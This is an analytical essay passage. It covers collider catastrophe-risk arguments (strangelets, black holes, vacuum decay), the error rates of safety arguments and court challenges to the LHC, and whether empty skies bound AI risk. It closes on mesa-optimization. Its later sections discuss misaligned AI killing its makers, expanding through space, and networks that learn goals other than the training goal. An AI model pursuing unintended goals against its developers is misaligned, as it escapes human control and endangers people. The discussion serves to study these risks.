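CERN's 2003 study group accepted that under the new theories black holes "will be produced", and it relied on evaporation to show that they would be harmless. The following year William Unruh, a physicist who had helped to establish that black holes evaporate, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real ones emit Hawking radiation "remains an open question". Unruh later told the *New York Times* that the LHC's critics had missed his point, and that for black holes not to evaporate, physics "would really, really have to be weird". But CERN had relied on a single effect that nobody had observed, and a leading expert on it had expressed doubts in print.

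The 2008 panel relied mainly on astronomy. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which reviewed the panel's work, valued evidence from nature more than theory and praised the panel for replacing "highly plausible theoretical concepts" with "irrefutable observational data".

Nobody had refuted the evaporation argument, but CERN no longer asked the public to rely on it alone. Johnson goes too far in listing it as "abandoned" and seeing the whole sequence as a series of retreats. The same committee wrote that the new work added layers of safety to the existing ones, and Giddings and Mangano began their paper with the reasons to expect black holes to decay. Ord and colleagues describe that paper as three arguments in sequence, starting with evaporation and ending with the survival of dense stars.

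His complaint about CERN's language is better founded. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The panel, using their work, wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and the Scientific Policy Committee then excluded "any possibility" of danger. As the papers moved up through CERN, the risk went from insignificant to inconceivable to impossible, although nobody had added any evidence along the way. (Johnson also criticises the committee for mentioning the Sun, which he thinks played no part in Giddings and Mangano's case. There he is mistaken, because they used the Sun to deal with electrically charged holes.)

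### What nature adds

The first black-hole argument was weakened by an unexamined assumption about the number of dimensions. Counting past collisions requires no such assumption, because cosmic rays have been colliding in however many dimensions exist. This kind of evidence can therefore cover mechanisms that nobody has proposed yet.

This helped CERN when critics raised new fears. One was that magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a north or south pole but not both, might make the protons in ordinary matter decay. As Johnson explains, CERN could reply much as it had on strangelets. If the LHC could make dangerous monopoles, cosmic rays hitting the atmosphere would have made them long ago.

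Another fear about the LHC could not be checked against a natural precedent. Alan Gillis, a science blogger, suggested that the liquid helium cooling the collider's magnets might explode in a "bosenova", an effect that physicists had produced in a small cloud of very cold rubidium atoms. Cosmic-ray evidence did not apply because the supposed danger did not involve collisions. Malcolm Fairbairn and Bob McElrath, two theorists at CERN, had to argue from the physics of the two substances that helium is too different from rubidium to behave this way.

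A natural bound also tends to need fewer theoretical premises. A physicist calculating whether a collision could trigger vacuum decay needs to know the energy of fields under conditions that no experiment has reached. Counting past collisions requires the number of cosmic rays, their energies, the size of the target and how long it has been exposed. Astronomers can measure most of these or estimate them to within a few orders of magnitude, and an error of that size hardly matters if the margin is twenty orders of magnitude.

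Evidence from nature also gives a number, which theory often fails to provide. In the 1940s, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They gave what Kent considers convincing physical reasons why it could not, but no probability. They also conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than they had assumed. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, had been prepared to stop if the chance of catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Such a figure could not have come from the study, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, thought Compton had made it up.

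Finally, outsiders can check a natural bound. Kent, Tegmark, Bostrom and Plaga, none of them collider physicists, all found something to question in the collider arguments. Much of what they needed was published data and fairly simple mathematics. When Johnson, a law professor, queried a figure in Kent's paper, Kent discovered that he had mistakenly doubled the Brookhaven committee's weakest bound. He corrected the error in 2015 and thanked Johnson.

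This last advantage shrinks as the arguments become more elaborate. John Ellis, a member of the 2008 panel, seemed to think that even well-educated physicists from other fields might not be able to follow Giddings and Mangano's paper. Johnson points out that Giddings and Mangano cited only one observational paper, published in 2007, for five of their eight white dwarfs. If that paper were wrong, three stars would remain, which would still be enough because the argument needs only one suitable star. But a reader has to understand a good deal of astrophysics to know that.

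### The theory inside every bound

Kent replies, as he did to Dar and colleagues in 2000, that no bound comes from observation alone. In 2003 he added that the theoretical case and the natural bounds are not independent. If theorists are wrong about strangelets, their reasons for thinking a disaster impossible may fail, and so may the assumptions they used to derive the bounds. Anyone combining the theoretical case with the bounds therefore has to do so very carefully.

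How much the evidence from nature relies on theory depends on the danger. The vacuum bound needs little theory beyond relativity. It assumes that a collision of a given kind and energy has the same effect wherever it happens, and that a bubble would spread at nearly the speed of light. The white-dwarf bound needs much more, including a model of how a black hole slows down and grows. But it assumes that black holes don't evaporate, so it doesn't depend on Hawking being right that they do. The bound for strangelets is the least independent of theory, because the same poorly understood properties determine whether a strangelet could form in a collider and whether one from a cosmic ray would have left a trace. This may be partly why Jaffe and colleagues preferred to rely on theory there, since their bounds could not give them much independent protection against a mistake in it.

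### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Ord and colleagues give a way to put numbers on such doubts. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X\mid A) + \bigl[1-P(A)\bigr]\,P(X\mid \neg A),$$

where $\neg A$ means that the argument is flawed. A safety report can provide only $P(X\mid A)$, the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right. The public needs to know $P(X)$.

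Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks that a disaster is unlikely and gives that a chance of one in a thousand too. The total is

$$10^{-9}\times 0.999 + 10^{-3}\times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6},$$

or one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Making the report's own number smaller would hardly change the result, because a bound of $10^{-9}$ and one of $10^{-30}$ leave the reader with almost the same risk.

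To show that one in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for flawed arguments, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other kinds of careful work:

| Kind of work | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Papers in the medical database MEDLINE that journals later retracted | 0.006% |
| The same, if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
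| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
| Spreadsheets in practical use | about 88% |

None of these closely resembles a safety review by several physicists, and many of the mistakes must have been harmless, since a statistical result can be wrong in the last digit without affecting the paper's conclusion. But retractions don't include flawed papers that nobody has noticed or that their authors have declined to withdraw.

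Mistakes can also enter at different levels. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity helps to keep it warm, so the underlying theory was incomplete. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954 understood the relevant theory but left a reaction of lithium-7 out of their model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. Ord and colleagues therefore split the chance that an argument is sound into three factors,

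$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C),$$

for an adequate theory $T$, an adequate model $M$ based on it, and correct calculations $C$.

By one count, Dar and colleagues' argument from supernovae has about 30 steps. If each step has even a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%. The argument put the risk of disaster at no more than $2 \times 10^{-8}$. The possibility of a mistake adds more to the risk than that, unless the chance of disaster given a mistake is below about one in 150,000.

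The last quantity, $P(X\mid\neg A)$, is the hardest to estimate. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues imagine a society willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths and put the chance of a flaw in the safety case at a generously low one in 10,000. The collider would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, were below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

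This seems the weakest part of their case, because most flaws in a safety argument do not make the disaster more plausible. The Brookhaven review's vacuum bound is missing a factor and its black-hole estimate contains an arithmetical error, but correcting them does not change its conclusions. Even if someone found a mistake in the white-dwarf calculation, a disaster would still require the LHC to make black holes that are stable, neutral and slow enough for the Earth to trap. A figure well below 0.15% looks defensible, though nobody can derive it with any precision.

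Ord and colleagues' formula can seem to make even dropping a pencil dangerous, since the argument that it won't destroy the world might contain a mistake. They answer that nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own approach. If there is a 90% chance that the approach is wrong and the reported risk of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance that it is right still raises the overall risk to about one in ten million.

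### The value of a second argument

The formula also explains why evidence from nature was worth having even where the theory looked strong. Take the same example and add a second argument that leads to the same conclusion. The second term now matters only if both arguments are flawed. If $q$ is the chance that the second is flawed when the first one is, and the chance of disaster when both fail is still one in a thousand, the total risk is about

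$$10^{-9} + 10^{-3}\times q\times 10^{-3}.$$

| Chance that the second argument fails if the first does | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Certain (the second argument adds nothing) | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (fully independent) | 1 in 500 million |

A fully independent second argument reduces the risk by a factor of 500. It doesn't have to be better than the first, as long as it would fail for different reasons. Kent's point about independence is important because most of that benefit disappears if even one in ten of the mistakes that ruin the first argument also ruins the second.

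Combining theory with astronomy helps because a mistake about quantum gravity would not change an astronomer's measurement of a white dwarf's temperature. Two theoretical arguments about the same black hole are more likely to share a hidden premise. Both Brookhaven estimates, for example, assumed three dimensions of space.

But arguments can also share authors and institutions. According to Johnson, all five members of CERN's 2008 panel came from its own Theory Division. One of them, Mangano, had also co-written the paper the panel relied on, and his co-author, Giddings, later took up a visiting post that CERN had granted him in 2006. Johnson remarks that it would be a scandal if a drug company assessed its own product this way. He also describes a 2008 lecture at CERN in which Ellis asked anyone who believed that microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then joked that he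 was holding a laser. None of this shows that the panel made a mistake, but colleagues who all want the same answer are more likely to overlook the same mistake. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team make an objective assessment and another argue that there is a danger, with the two repeatedly criticising each other's work.

### How small is small enough

Even a sound bound on the risk may be too weak. Kent multiplied Dar and colleagues' limit of $2 \times 10^{-8}$ by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths.

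Kent anticipated the objection that this is just a trick of arithmetic, since the real outcome would be either no deaths or six billion. He answered with two common principles of risk analysis. A gamble is generally no better than the average of its outcomes, which is why people pay for insurance even though insurers make a profit. And the loss of $N$ lives is at least $N$ times as bad as the loss of one. Together they imply that a $2 \times 10^{-8}$ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people. Kent guessed that most people would set the acceptable number of certain deaths from RHIC below ten, and was sure that no government would have approved the machine if it were certain to kill 120. Alvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the limit, called the multiplication "absurd".

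The 120 deaths are an upper limit, not a forecast. Kent stressed that if current theory is right, the risk from RHIC is exactly zero. He was criticizing the claim that the bound was reassuring by itself. He argued that anyone who makes that claim should be willing to run the experiment even if the true risk were as high as the bound allows. Dar and colleagues had also written that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were at that limit, the planet would have about a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time.

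Kent then calculated that the total risk would have to be below about $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ to keep the expected number of deaths below one. British policy on nuclear waste was stricter. It aimed to keep the chance of an accident that would typically kill a handful of people below one in a million per year. Scaled up to the world's population, that is a limit of about $10^{-15}$ per year. Kent also thought that future lives should count. If ten billion people could live on the Earth at any one time for the next billion years, with lifespans of about a century, its destruction would mean the loss of $10^{17}$ lives, and the limit falls to $10^{-22}$ per year.

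Among the bounds based on evidence from nature, Dar and colleagues' limit fails all three standards. The Brookhaven committee's preferred lunar bound of $2 \times 10^{-11}$ corresponds to about 0.12 expected deaths, so it only just meets the first standard and fails the other two. The vacuum bound for gold collisions meets all three, even after correction for the missing factor.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the risk with that of an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, which Kent put at between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$ per year. On this view, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one. Dar and colleagues' limit comes to $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per year, which is close to the borderline. Kent did not accept the comparison. He pointed out that everyone now alive will die of something, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a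 year could not excuse itself by saying that their deaths made little difference to the total. He took more seriously the objection that he had left out the benefits of research, which might one day save many lives. He replied that such benefits could justify taking a risk, but not calling it negligible.

### Who was persuaded

Britain's Institute of Physics and the executive committee of the American Physical Society's Division of Particles and Fields endorsed the 2008 report. Stephen Hawking called the LHC "absolutely safe", although he also said he would expect a Nobel Prize if it made black holes that behaved as he had predicted. But Johnson reports that Ellis told colleagues at CERN about a public opinion poll in which most people thought the LHC was not worth the risk.

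Martin Rees is hard to place on either side. He and Hut produced the first cosmic-ray bound in 1983, and physicists have relied on it ever since. Twenty years later, in *Our Final Hour*, his book warning of the dangers facing humanity this century, he described how a strangelet might destroy the Earth. Kent thanked Rees for discussions but made clear that the people he thanked did not necessarily share Kent's views.

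Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge known for applying economics to law, was not persuaded. In *Catastrophe* (2004) he calculated the costs and benefits of RHIC. He valued each life at \$50,000, because people demand little compensation for very small risks, and doubled the total to allow for future generations. This put the cost of human extinction at \$600 trillion, or \$500 trillion after discounting. He assumed a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster per year, for an expected loss of \$500 million over ten years. RHIC itself would cost \$1.7 billion and bring benefits of \$2.1 billion, a figure he admitted was arbitrary. That left a net loss of \$100 million, and Posner concluded that the experiment was probably not worth running.

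Johnson showed how fragile this result is. By assuming slightly higher benefits and \$35,000 per life, he turned the loss into a gain of \$1.1 billion. (He left out the doubling for future generations, but including it only reduces the gain to about \$950 million.) The probability matters just as much. Posner's figure is 50 times Dar and colleagues' limit. With their limit, the expected loss falls to \$10 million, and Posner's method gives a gain of \$390 million. Posner therefore disagreed with the physicists largely about whether to trust their limit.

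The courts never decided that question. In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American participation in the LHC until the government had prepared an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the dispute was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she dismissed the case because the United States' part in the project was too small to bring it under the National Environmental Policy Act. She suggested that the debate belonged in the political process. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, ruling that a speculative fear of harm did not entitle Wagner to sue.

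A plaintiff in Germany sued to make the government use its membership of CERN to stop the LHC from running at full power. She lost, and in 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint because she had not explained coherently how the collisions could cause the damage she feared. No other court came as close to considering the physics. A Swiss court dismissed a related case because CERN has immunity under its treaty with Switzerland, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons.

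Johnson thought judges could do better. American courts can forbid an activity because of a danger that has not yet caused harm. He cites a 1946 ruling against a coal company whose mining might have caused a landslide onto a railway, in which the judges wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". A judge who can't check the physics of black holes can still ask how new the theory is, how many assumptions it needs, and whether the experts have an interest in the answer. Johnson thought CERN would do badly on these questions, but he was undecided whether anyone should stop the LHC.

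The legal position in the United States was much the same years later. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, explains that federal agencies largely decide for themselves whether their experiments are safe enough. The government is immune from most lawsuits unless Congress has agreed to them, and the main statutes that waive this immunity date from 1946, before agencies ran research on this scale. When agencies regulate others, they often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. By 2016 the Department of Energy had upgraded RHIC and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

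### What a strong natural bound needs

The collider cases suggest five conditions for a natural experiment to give strong reassurance. Each condition failed for at least one of the arguments physicists tried.

| Condition | Why it matters | An argument that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Nature has run many more trials than the experiment will | The limit on the risk is about $3n/N$ | Gold-on-gold collisions on the Moon, which has too little gold for a useful limit |
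| The trials were at least as extreme | A danger might appear only above some energy or size | Iron collisions at the AGS's energy, used as a substitute for gold collisions at RHIC's |
| The same mechanism would have operated, including after the collision | A product that escapes or breaks up leaves no evidence | Neutral black holes made in the Earth, most of which would fly straight out |
| A disaster would have been visible | Survival means little if nobody could have noticed the damage | Stars with small strange cores, which astronomers could hardly detect |
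| Observers would have survived to see it | Otherwise they will find a clean record whatever the risk | Vacuum decay, which would have removed the observers as well |

Ellis overlooked the fourth condition when he told his colleagues in 2008 that the best way to end the argument was to switch on the LHC. He said everyone would know within weeks that the panel was right but, as Johnson pointed out, a trapped black hole could grow for a very long time before anyone noticed.

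Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Counting only lunar collisions at RHIC's energy, with a projectile as heavy as gold, brings the comparison closer to the planned experiment but leaves far fewer collisions to count. Physicists usually had to accept a less exact match to get more trials, then use theory to argue that the difference didn't matter. For the helium in the LHC's magnets, there were no natural trials to count, so physicists had to reply with theory alone.

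## The absence of visible alien machines as evidence about AI risk

Cosmic rays naturally produce collisions like those in a collider, but the only comparable natural evidence about advanced AI would come from other civilisations that had built it. Some of that AI might have been misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. If its goals required energy and raw materials, it might have spread from star to star and changed the appearance of whole galaxies. Astronomers have seen no galaxies changed in this way, which might put an upper limit on the risk from AI, just as cosmic-ray evidence does for the risk from colliders.

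### The Great Filter

Most of this debate uses the framework that the economist Robin Hanson set out in *The Great Filter* (1998). He listed nine steps from a suitable star system to a "colonization explosion", including the first self-copying molecules, complex cells, sex and tool-using animals. Humanity is at the eighth step. Life on Earth has tended to fill every niche it can reach, so he expected at least some descendants of any technological species to settle other stars. He thought self-reproducing machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram might be able to do this within a few centuries.

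An expansion like this should be easy to see, since collecting much of a star's light, for example, would change its spectrum. Yet none of the billion trillion stars in our past seems to have produced such an expansion, so at least one of the steps must be extremely improbable. Hanson called the whole obstacle the Great Filter. Nick Bostrom's *Where are they* compares it to rolling dice many billions of times and ending up with nothing.

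If the improbable step is in our past, such as the origin of life, humanity may already be through the worst. If it is still ahead, nearly every civilisation at our stage fails. Hanson considered any discovery of alien life bad news because it would suggest that the early steps are easy. He thought most of the filter was probably biological, but because it might still be ahead, he suggested special caution about several dangers, including "world-destroying physics experiments".

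### Why an expanding AI cannot be the filter

Katja Grace argued in 2010, in *SIA says AI is no big threat*, that an AI that takes over the reachable universe cannot be a filter that lies ahead of us, because it would itself be the expansion that the filter prevents. If humanity is going to create such an AI, then we are the first in our part of the universe to get this far, and the whole filter is behind us.

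A later forum post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, points out that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should therefore fear an expanding AI, and vice versa. It quotes Hanson's remark that the disaster ahead can't be an unfriendly superintelligence "because that should be visible".

This does not make an expanding AI unlikely. In the same post's example, a planet has a one-in-a-googol ($10^{-100}$) chance of producing intelligent life, and that life has a one-in-ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. The sky would look empty, but our chance of disaster would still be 90%.

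Grace's stronger conclusion, that an AI takeover of this kind is improbable, depends on the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which weights each hypothesis by the number of observers in our situation. Some philosophers would apply the same rule to vacuum decay. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely. Under one, a single civilisation reaches our stage and expands. Under the other, a thousand reach our stage and only one expands. SIA favours the second by a thousand to one, so our chance of starting an expansion falls from about 50% to about 0.2%.

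But something has to stop the other 999. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, used the same rule to argue that much of the filter probably lies ahead of us. An AI that killed its makers and then didn't spread into space could be part of that filter, and SIA would make that outcome more likely. The rule is disputed, and Garisto's objection to it applies here too.

### Two questions about AI

The sky can provide evidence about whether AI expands, but much less about whether it destroys the civilisation that built it.

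| | The AI expands through space | The AI stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Its makers die | Visible from far away | Almost no trace |
| Its makers survive | Visible from far away | Hard to detect |

A well-aligned AI might expand just as visibly as a misaligned one if its makers wanted to settle other stars, and astronomers could not easily tell the two apart. They also could not easily distinguish a planet whose inhabitants died in an AI takeover from one that was never inhabited.

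Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, which is one reason to expect even a hostile AI to expand. The forum discussion *Note that AI is certainly not a great filter* includes this argument and the reply that an AI could cause its makers' extinction without colonising the universe. An AI that only stimulated its own reward signal might have little use for other stars. A war fought with AI-controlled weapons could destroy the AI as well as the people.

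Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, relies on outcomes of this kind. (Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, had raised a similar possibility a year earlier.) Garrett, a radio astronomer, argues that AI develops much faster than spaceflight, so it destroys nearly every civilisation while it is still confined to one planet. He then uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying the rate at which they appear by their average lifetime $L$. With optimistic assumptions about biology, he gets

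$$N \approx 0.01\,L.$$

If civilisations last only 100 to 200 years after they start using radio, there are one or two in the galaxy at any time, which is consistent with the failure of radio searches to find any.

If we see no alien machines because AI destroys civilisations, it must have destroyed nearly all of them. If a new civilisation appears every hundred years, about 100 million appear over ten billion years. If AI destroyed 99% of them, a million would be left, and any one of those could have settled the galaxy. The explanation also requires that the AIs did not spread either. Garrett acknowledges that machines would be well suited to interstellar travel and could spread through the galaxy. He suggests that a catastrophe might destroy both the machines and their makers, but he also describes a superintelligence that kills its makers with an engineered virus, and gives no reason why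 that superintelligence would not spread.

His conclusion that civilisations are short-lived also follows only if they arise often. He assumes a one-in-ten chance that a habitable planet develops life, intelligence and technology, but notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower. If the chance were one in a trillion, the galaxy would probably be silent even if civilisations lasted ten billion years.

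### The unknown number of trials

The collider bounds started from a count of natural collisions. The corresponding count here is the number $N$ of civilisations that have reached the stage of building advanced AI, close enough and long enough ago for us to see the result. If each has a chance $p$ of starting a visible expansion, the chance of seeing no such expansion is again $(1-p)^N$.

| Civilisations that have reached this stage ($N$) | Chance of an empty sky if $p$ is one half | Upper limit on $p$ (95% confidence) |
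|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None |
| 10 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 10,000 | About $10^{-3010}$ | 0.03% |

If there are no other civilisations, the absence of visible alien machines is no evidence about $p$. If there were ten, it would set a weak limit on $p$, and if there were ten thousand, a fairly strong one.

Even the strong limit would not be reassuring. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon without consequence is a safe outcome, but a civilisation that never expands may well be extinct. If 10,000 civilisations had reached our stage and none had expanded, our own chance of settling the galaxy would also be below 0.03%, with or without AI. A larger number of such civilisations would be more worrying, because it would lower that limit further.

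Some people treat a large $N$ as obvious. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, another forum post, argues that unless we are unique, something must stop civilisations from growing without limit, so an AI that seeks unlimited resources is not the danger to worry about. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows why there is a serious possibility that we are unique, or nearly so.

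"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a simplified example. Suppose that the chance of intelligent life around a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average value of 0.1 for each gives one chance in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. But if all nine factors vary over their full ranges, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

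The real uncertainties are far larger. Nobody knows how often life starts on a suitable planet, and Sandberg and colleagues represent this with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. They also allow for uncertainty in the other terms of the Drake equation. The mean number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32. They find a 52% chance that the number is below one and a 38% chance that it is below $10^{-10}$, in which case we are probably alone in the observable universe.

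These figures limit how much anyone can learn about AI from the empty sky. On the same assumptions, the chance that no other civilisation has *ever* arisen in our galaxy must be between about 38% and 52%. It is below 52% because many civilisations may have arisen and disappeared. If no other civilisation has ever arisen, the sky would be empty whatever AI usually does. So even if civilisations nearly always started a visible expansion, the chance of seeing nothing would still be at least 38%, compared with 100% if they never did. Seeing nothing can therefore reduce the odds that they nearly always do, relative to never, by a factor of at most about 2.6, or 1.9 if the 38% is replaced by 52%. The LHC argument has no comparable limit because $N$ is known to be enormous.

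Sandberg and colleagues similarly conclude that the failure to find aliens is "only very weak evidence" about whether humanity will soon go extinct. When they account for that failure, their median estimate of how often life begins falls by a factor of between 7 and $10^{37}$, depending on which observations they use, while their median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime falls by a factor of about two at most. This evidence could become stronger if biologists found that life starts easily, because much more of the remaining uncertainty would then be about what happens to civilisations.

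### Observers live where the machines have not arrived

The calculation so far assumes that we would be here to see an expansion. But if machines had reached the Solar System long ago and used its material, humans would probably never have evolved. The same observation selection effect weakens the evidence against vacuum decay.

How much it matters depends on speed. Take all the expansions that began early enough for their light to have reached us by now. If the machines travel at speed $v$ and start from random places, a fraction $(v/c)^3$ of those expansions would already have arrived here, where $c$ is the speed of light. Only the remaining

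$$1-\left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^3$$

could be visible to people on an untouched Earth. That is 88% at half the speed of light, 27% at nine tenths and 3% at 99%. In the last case, for every expansion that astronomers could watch, about 33 would have prevented there being any astronomers. The warning would also be short. Machines that set out from 100 million light years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about a million years after the first sign of them.

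Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, build a model of the universe around this effect. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and stops only when it meets another. The definition does not depend on who is in charge, so a grabby civilisation could be a misaligned AI or a society that uses machines for its own ends. It could even be one that sets off vacuum decay, if it expands at the speed of light.

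Hanson and colleagues start from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early. If intelligent life needs $n$ very improbable steps, the chance of completing them within a time $T$ rises as $T^n$. With their middle estimate of six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Some small stars will last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so most intelligent life should appear far in the future. To explain why we appeared so early, they propose that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that evolves independently has to do so before then.

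They then estimate the speed of expansion from the absence of visible grabby civilisations. Slow ones would appear in the sky as regions much larger than the full Moon, so grabby civilisations probably expand at more than half the speed of light. By this estimate, these civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and our descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The absence of visible alien machines is therefore compatible with expanding AI being common.

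A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* objected to explanations of this kind. If expansions are common and fast, most civilisations that see an empty sky should live much earlier in the history of the universe than we do. Hanson and colleagues would reply that we *are* early. Whether we are depends on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. Many astronomers doubt that they can, because such planets face intense flares and often keep one side permanently towards the star. If these planets are unsuitable and the number of hard steps is low, there is much less need for a deadline.

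The model also links the chance that a civilisation like ours becomes grabby to the number of quiet civilisations, but it doesn't give that chance on its own. With six hard steps, we should expect at least one other civilisation to have existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one. To expect one to be active there now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million, assuming that quiet civilisations last a million years. If humanity has a good chance of becoming grabby, we have probably always been alone in the galaxy.

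Tegmark and Bostrom's argument from the Earth's late formation avoids part of the selection problem, and it would apply to machines that prevent new observers from evolving. But it only limits how often such machines overrun a given place. Estimating the chance that any one civilisation produces them again requires knowing how many civilisations there have been.

### Searches for alien engineering

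Astronomers have searched for large-scale alien engineering mainly by looking for its waste heat. A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure, or swarm of structures, that surrounds a star to collect its energy. Most of that energy should end up as heat, whatever it is used for, and this would make the star unusually bright in the infrared.

The Ĝ survey is the search that comes closest to a cosmic-ray bound, because the number of trials is known. It examined about 100,000 galaxies and, as Sandberg and colleagues report, found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. If the surveyed galaxies are typical, fewer than about 3 in 100,000 contain a civilisation using that much. But each trial is a galaxy rather than a civilisation, so if none of those galaxies has ever contained a civilisation, the result is not evidence about what AI does.

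Searches within our galaxy have produced candidates. *Project Hephaistos*, led from Uppsala University, checked about five million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years) and in 2024 announced seven M dwarfs (small, cool stars) with unexplained infrared light. The extra light would fit structures that intercept 7% to 17% of each star's output. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) describes another search, by Gabriella Contardo and David Hogg, that found 54 candidates.

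A more ordinary explanation was that distant, dusty galaxies lay almost directly behind the stars. The infrared satellite WISE, which supplied the data, could not separate objects that appear so close together. According to *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), Andrew Blain calculated that one rare type of dusty galaxy is common enough for chance alignments to account for all seven candidates.

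The James Webb Space Telescope observed two of them in July and September 2025 to test this. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. Most of the light at 5.6 micrometres came from the star, but the galaxy dominated at 10 and 15 micrometres, so the excess came from the galaxy. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, studied all seven candidates and three similar objects. The stars look like normal M dwarfs. Except for the two that Webb observed, their infrared light still has no clear explanation, though background galaxies are the obvious possibility.

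A confirmed Dyson sphere would remove the largest weakness in the argument by showing that $N$ is not zero, even though it would not reveal whether its builders were still alive.

Machines might also spread without building anything so conspicuous. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) describes the astronomer Sergey Popov's proposal that rational AI might see no point in galactic expansion if the usual motives for it are prestige and romance. Ivliev disagrees because settling other systems would protect a civilisation's knowledge against local disasters, but he expects the expansion to be quiet. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would have a kinetic energy of $4.5 \times 10^{13}$ joules, about what a square kilometre of solar collectors near the Earth's orbit receives in nine hours. The probe could cross the galaxy in around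 ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

Ivliev treats the absence of such probes from the Solar System as evidence that no civilisation near enough to reach us has developed far enough to send them. This is hard to accept, because nobody has searched the Solar System well enough to find an inactive 10-kilogram object. If expansion is usually this hard to detect, the waste-heat surveys are weak evidence too. If there is a 20% chance that we would have missed it, the empty sky can shift the odds by a factor of at most about 2, rather than 2.6.

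## Biological evolution as evidence about AI risk

Nobody knows how many civilisations elsewhere have built advanced AI, but natural selection on Earth has produced at least one species that can. Some writers on AI risk compare natural selection to training an AI. Selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception, so training an AI for one goal might also produce a mind with other goals. Writers also compare AI to modern humans, whose spread harmed other human species, large animals and great apes, and suggest that more capable machines might be as bad for us.

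### Training for one goal and getting another

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour by hand. They start with a neural network, which contains a huge number of adjustable values called parameters, and use an algorithm called gradient descent to adjust these gradually until the network scores well on its training tasks. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what happens if the finished network pursues a goal of its own. It calls the training algorithm the base optimizer, and it calls a network a mesa-optimizer if the network searches for ways to reach a goal. A mesa-optimizer can score well in training even if its goal matches the training goal only on the training tasks.

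In one example, developers reward a network for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The network might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would score the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, a network that had learned to look for red things would skilfully make its way to a red object instead of a door.

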